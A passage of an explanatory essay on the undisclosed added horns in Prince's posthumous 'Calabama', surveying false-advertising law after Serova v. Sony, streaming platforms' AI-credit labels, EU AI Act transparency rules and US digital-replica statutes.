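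Accurate sleeve notes would have prevented this, but they would not have settled whether the horns belonged there. The Hendrix albums show as much, and so does a case raised by a reader of The Second Disc. In 2002, reissues of Ozzy Osbourne's first two solo albums replaced the original bass and drum parts with new ones. Osbourne was alive, so nobody had to guess what he wanted. Fans hated the change anyway, and later reissues restored the original parts. The fans evidently cared about the original recordings regardless of what Osbourne wanted.

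### Releasing both versions

The October EP includes a labeled raw version of "Calabama," which addresses the complaint about the historical document and lets people judge the horns by ear. Listeners who prefer the horns lose nothing, and students of Prince's methods get a rare chance to compare the original tape with someone else's idea of how to finish it.

The EP would have worked better if it had come out with the album on August 28. It came out six weeks later, as a concession, and people who bought the *Timeless* CD still own only the altered version. The choice of version for the main album also matters, because most people will hear "Calabama" once, on *Timeless* or in a playlist, and will never look for the other one. If the estate had put the 2003 recording on the album and the version with new horns on the EP, it would have released the same music and caused much less offense.

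People who think Prince's unreleased music should stay unreleased would still object, and they now have more of it to object to. People who take his 1998 remarks as an instruction will say the horns are wrong even if the estate labels them clearly and offers a second version.

Much of the music in the Vault doesn't raise this question. Sony Music UK's *The Prince Estate releases ‘Welcome 2 America’ in partnership with Legacy Recordings* describes an album that Prince made in 2010 with the bassist Tal Wilkenfeld and the drummer Chris Coleman, and which came out only after his death. The Las Vegas concert that Aagaard reviewed, released on November 27, 2026, already had its horn section.

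## What must listeners be told about added parts or AI?

The closest legal case is about whether Michael Jackson sang three songs on *Michael*, which Sony released in 2010, the year after his death. The songs came from the New Jersey basement studio of Edward Cascio, whose family had befriended Jackson. According to the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Serova v. Sony Music Entertainment* (Jenkins, 2022), people including Jackson's mother, three of his brothers and two of his children reportedly disputed the vocals even before the album came out.

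Sony replied that it had "complete confidence" in its research. A lawyer for the Jackson estate published an open letter naming people who believed the voice was Jackson's, including six former producers or engineers who had listened to the raw vocals. The back cover then read "9 previously unreleased vocal tracks performed by Michael Jackson."

Smith, writing for the consumer group Truth in Advertising, reports that a fan named Vera Serova sued in 2014 on behalf of California buyers. Serova had bought the CD and apparently hired an audio expert, who thought it "very likely" that someone else was singing. She accused Sony and the Jackson estate of breaking two California consumer laws, one against claiming that a product has characteristics it lacks and one against misleading advertising. She also accused Cascio and his associates of fraud.

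Sony asked the court to throw out the consumer claims under a state law meant to stop meritless lawsuits over speech on public issues. To get a quick ruling, it let the court assume, for this motion only, that Jackson had not sung the three songs. Some news outlets mistook this for a confession. The trial court let Serova continue with her claims about the packaging and a video commercial, but rejected her claim about the open letter, which it did not consider advertising. An appeals court then sided with Sony on the remaining claims, largely because the company had no personal knowledge of who was singing.

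### Why the court ruled against Sony

The First Amendment protects many false statements, but a state may ban false advertising. Sony's motion therefore depended on whether the back cover and the video counted as advertising. On August 18, 2022, the California Supreme Court unanimously ruled that they did. It considered who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Sony was selling an album, shoppers were reading the cover, and the sentence on it described the product.

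Sony argued that a singer's identity is part of understanding the art. Jenkins answered that this is why a false claim about the singer can harm buyers. Sony also said its claim was too closely connected to the music to count as ordinary advertising. But the company did not have to print the claim to sell the album.

The argument most relevant to "Calabama" was Sony's claim that it could not readily verify who had sung, and so had not known its statement was false. The court replied that a false claim misleads buyers equally whatever the seller knows, and that excusing ignorance would reward "turning a blind eye." *California Supreme Court reaffirms strict liability for false advertising in Serova*, by the legal scholar Tushnet (2022), describes this rule as strict liability, which means that a seller can be liable for an honest mistake.

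The court could draw on older music cases, including one from 1987 in which a record company had marketed eight albums as featuring Jimi Hendrix, though he was only a background player on them or did not play on them at all.

The court decided only that consumer law could apply to Sony's statements. It left open whether they were false or misleading enough to make Sony liable. The legal blog UCL Practitioner's *Supreme Court holds UCL and CLRA claims survive SLAPP challenge* (2022) gives a correct but incomplete summary of the decision, which is that commercial sellers may not misrepresent who made an artistic work.

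No court ever decided who sang on the record. In July 2022, the Jackson estate and Sony took the three songs off streaming services. According to The Fader's *Three Michael Jackson songs removed from streaming over ongoing claims of impersonation* (2022), a spokesperson said that this had "nothing to do with their authenticity." The two sides then settled on undisclosed terms. According to Complete Music Update, removing the songs was seemingly part of the deal. The court still issued its opinion because the issues were important, and the opinion set a clear rule about selling records.

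### Would the ruling cover "nothing was added"?

Charles F. Spicer Jr.'s remark at the *Timeless* release party resembles the promise on Jackson's album in some ways. He was one of the estate's managers, promoting its album and describing the recordings on it. Under the court's reasoning, his not knowing about the horns would be no defense.

A buyer who sued over the remark would still have trouble. Spicer was answering a question, so his statement is more like the Jackson estate's open letter than like a printed promise. Serova did not appeal the ruling on that letter, so the Supreme Court never reviewed it. Buyers also have to show that a false statement cost them money. Few people can have bought the album because of what Spicer said, since he spoke on the day it came out and corrected himself four days later.

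The advertising is a better target for a legal claim. Stereogum reports that the estate advertised *Timeless* as a collection of original recordings from 1977 to 2016, and the sleeve dated "Calabama" to 2003. Those descriptions reached many more people than Spicer did. But almost everything on the song comes from 2003, and the sleeve listed the horn players. A judge could easily decide that a few bars of added horns were too minor to mislead a reasonable buyer, whereas anyone who buys a Michael Jackson album expects to hear Jackson sing.

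The ruling also doesn't require a seller to volunteer information. If Spicer had declined to answer and the sleeve had given no dates, fans would have had the same complaint about the horns but a much weaker legal claim. The ruling interprets California's consumer laws, while the party was in Minnesota, which has its own. No lawsuit over *Timeless* has turned up in any state.

The estate may have taken a bigger legal risk when it later denied that anyone had used AI at all. If someone found a generated part, the estate could not defend itself in California by saying that an engineer had never mentioned it. It could still argue that it was replying to critics, not advertising, and after *Serova* nobody can be sure how a court would classify an Instagram post that does both.

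### How streaming services label AI

Consumer law applies to what sellers say about a record. The newer AI rules also call for sellers to disclose information unprompted, mostly in the credits on streaming services.

Record labels send those credits in formats designed by DDEX, an industry standards organization. In September 2025, Spotify announced that it was helping DDEX develop a standard for AI credits. According to Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception*, the standard lets artists show whether they used AI for the vocals, the instruments or post-production (the work done after recording). Dynamoi, a music promotion company, advises musicians to credit AI mastering of a human song under post-production, and to credit AI for the vocals, instruments and composition of a song made entirely with Suno.

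These categories are a big improvement on a single "AI" label because they separate an imitated voice from a generated trumpet, and both from software that only cleaned up the sound. But source separation and noise removal would presumably go under post-production with mastering, so a listener who saw that credit wouldn't know which of the three an engineer had used.

Spotify began showing AI credits on April 16, 2026, as a test with the distributor DistroKid, according to We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026). By August, musicians and labels were submitting tens of thousands of credits a day. But Spotify shows them only when an artist discloses AI use through a label or distributor, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge*, so a song without an AI credit may still contain AI.

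Apple Music made the opposite assumption when it introduced its own tags for artwork, recordings, compositions and videos on March 4, 2026. Record labels apply the recording tag when AI generates "a material portion" of the sound, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. Anthony (2026), in *Apple’s New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse*, points out that Apple described the tags as both required and optional, and took a missing tag to mean that nobody had used AI. Anthony objects that these are incompatible systems. If tags are required, a missing one may be a violation, so it can't safely be taken as evidence that a record is free of AI.

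On August 20, eight days before *Timeless* came out, Apple made AI tags mandatory for music on its service. *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reports that Apple announced the rule in an email to the industry and promised listeners a visible "Made With AI" label later in the year. Apple also has a tool for checking whether record labels have tagged their music honestly, according to the French report *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés* (Belfiore, 2026). But record labels still judge what counts as a material amount of AI, and a few seconds of generated horns in a three-and-a-half-minute song might or might not qualify.

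So if "Calabama" has no AI tag, an Apple listener may take that as a statement that no AI was involved, while a Spotify listener learns nothing from it. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that disclosure on individual platforms is not enough, and that terms such as "AI-assisted" need to mean the same thing at every company that handles a song.

Deezer uses its own software to detect AI music instead of waiting for labels to disclose it. In 2025 it removed fully AI-generated tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists. Such tracks made up more than half of daily uploads for the first time in July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026), a Chinese article about Apple's new rules. Removing these tracks is useful against mass-produced songs, but the policy would not apply to a Prince recording with one generated part, even if Deezer's software could detect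 it.

### Policies against impersonators

Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has used another label, an "AI Persona" badge, to mark the profiles of artists who appear not to exist. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*, mentions the Velvet Sundown, a fake band that attracted many streams in 2025 with generated pictures of its members. By default, Spotify does not recommend music from these profiles. Spotify says the badge is about an artist's public identity, not how the music was made. Prince was a real person, so even a wholly generated song would not put the badge on his profile.

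Spotify also forbids imitations of a singer's voice unless the singer has authorized them, according to a company announcement quoted by TipRanks' *Spotify announces new AI policies to crackdown on deepfakes, misleading content*. This rule protects Prince's estate from strangers who upload fake Prince songs. Because Prince is dead, Spotify would presumably accept the estate's permission instead, even for a fake the estate made itself.

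The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, decided in 2023 that only human creators can win them. A recording with some AI in it can still compete if the human contribution is meaningful and relevant to the category. A vocal performance award, for example, needs a human vocal performance. "Now and Then," which has a real Lennon vocal, won under these rules. AI-generated horns in one bridge probably would not have disqualified "Calabama" either. The rules determine who can win and don't require anyone to tell listeners about AI.

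### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further and legally requires some disclosure. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, took effect on August 2, 2026, less than four weeks before *Timeless* came out.

That date is easy to get wrong because the EU delayed other parts of the law. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment in July moved the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 but left the transparency rules in place, with one narrow exception. Companies whose generators were already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to start marking the generators' output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), but that extension has now ended.

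The company that makes the generator, such as Suno, must mark its output as artificial in a form that other software can read. A listener would not hear this mark. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user gives them, which should cover most noise removal.

People who use AI professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. An AI imitation of Prince's voice presented as real would clearly qualify. In an obviously artistic work, the publisher can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment, so a line in the credits might be enough.

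AI-generated horns are a harder case because they would sound like a real session but not necessarily like any particular musicians, so a court might not consider them a deepfake. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission has published guidelines and that a voluntary code of practice covers marking AI content, but neither has the authority of a court decision.

The Act can apply to an American company when people in the EU use the output of its AI. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. FEDIL adds that publishers do not have to label material they generated and published before August 2, but *Timeless* came out too late for that exemption. The Act is the most demanding disclosure law that applies to the album, but it does not cover the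 one addition the estate admitted, because the contributors, Boyer, Crutchfield and Grissett, are human.

### Laws on digital copies of dead performers

Several American states have passed laws against unauthorized digital copies of performers, mostly since AI made convincing copies easy to make. Under these laws, the right to object generally belongs to the performer's heirs, not to fans.

Since January 2025, California law has let a dead celebrity's heirs or other rights holders sue anyone who puts a realistic digital copy of the celebrity's voice in a recording without permission. They can claim at least $10,000, and the protection lasts for 70 years after the death. Remixing and remastering with the copyright owner's approval do not count as making a digital copy, so the law would not cover James's ordinary work on *Timeless*.

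New York's law would not cover Prince, because it applies only to performers who lived in the state when they died and who died after it took effect in 2021. As passed, the law could protect the maker of a digital copy from liability if audiences were given a conspicuous disclaimer. The state strengthened the requirement for heirs' consent in December 2025.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice against imitations as well as direct copies. It also lets people sue the makers of tools whose main purpose is producing unauthorized copies. The rights last ten years after death, and then for as long as the heirs keep using them commercially. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf.

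The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. Under the version introduced in Congress in April 2025, heirs could control digital copies for up to 70 years after a death if they kept using the right.

All of these laws depend on permission, which usually comes from the estate after a performer dies. If Prince's estate had added an imitated vocal to "Calabama," it would have had the permission it needed. A fan who felt cheated would have to rely on consumer law and point to a false statement, as Serova did.

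Minnesota, where Prince lived and died, considered a law of this kind because of him. In May 2016, weeks after his death, legislators introduced the PRINCE Act, short for "Personal Rights in Names Can Endure." Minnesota courts recognized a living person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, but had not settled whether heirs inherited it. The bill would have given heirs control of a person's name, voice and likeness for at least 50 years after death. Critics thought the bill was too broad and rushed, and its sponsors withdrew it the same month.

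The bill would have strengthened the estate's legal position against people selling unlicensed Prince T-shirts and, later, AI imitations of his voice. It would not have given fans a right to know about the horns on "Calabama," or required Prince's heirs to respect his objections to posthumous manipulation.

### Four versions of "Calabama"

The table shows how these rules apply to the version the estate released and to three others it could have made, assuming that each came out on August 28, 2026, and that nobody made false claims about it.

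| Version | What someone would have to disclose | Who discloses it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live horns from 2026 | Nothing under the AI rules | Nobody | Nobody |
| AI-generated horns | A tag on Apple Music if they are a "material portion"; a machine-readable mark under EU law | The label for the tag; the generator's maker for the mark | Apple, which plans to show listeners a label; software that can read the mark |
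| AI noise removal | Probably nothing; the label could add a post-production credit on Spotify | The label, if it chooses | Spotify and its listeners |
| Imitated Prince vocal | A tag on Apple Music if it is a "material portion"; a deepfake disclosure under EU law | The label for the tag; the estate, if it used the AI, for the deepfake | Apple and its listeners; the public in the EU |

The maker of an older AI generator would have had until December 2 to add the EU mark, so even AI-generated horns might legally have been released in August without it. Spotify would also accept credits for AI instruments or vocals in the second and fourth cases, but it does not appear to require them.

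The differences between the rows make sense as AI policy, because an imitated vocal can deceive people and noise removal usually can't. But the rules don't cover the undisclosed live horns that *Timeless* fans complained about.

A rule that covered both live and generated parts would require a date beside every part recorded after the artist's death. This would not be difficult to adopt, because DDEX already has a separate format for studio information, called RIN, which can record who played what, where and when. Labels would need to fill it in, and streaming services would need to show the dates to listeners.

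### What a full credit would have said

For "Calabama," the estate could have provided most of the details it now promises for future releases in a few lines on the original sleeve:

> Prince composed, arranged and produced the song, sang, and played all instruments except those credited to others here. John Blackwell played drums. Joe Lipinski engineered the recording at Paisley Park on January 21, 2003. In 2026, Greg Boyer (trombone), Adrian Crutchfield (saxophone) and Lynn Grissett (trumpet) added new horns in the bridge, and Chris James made a new mix and master.

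The estate has not disclosed who wrote the new horn line or whether Prince's synthesizer is still audible beneath it. The sleeve could have included a note such as "synthesizer retained" or "synthesizer muted in the bridge."

If the estate also wanted to rule out AI, it could have added the line "No AI-generated instruments or imitated vocals." James could then have named any software he used for separation, noise removal, mixing or mastering. Fans would have learned more from this than from "no AI," and the estate could have checked it with one engineer before printing the sleeve.
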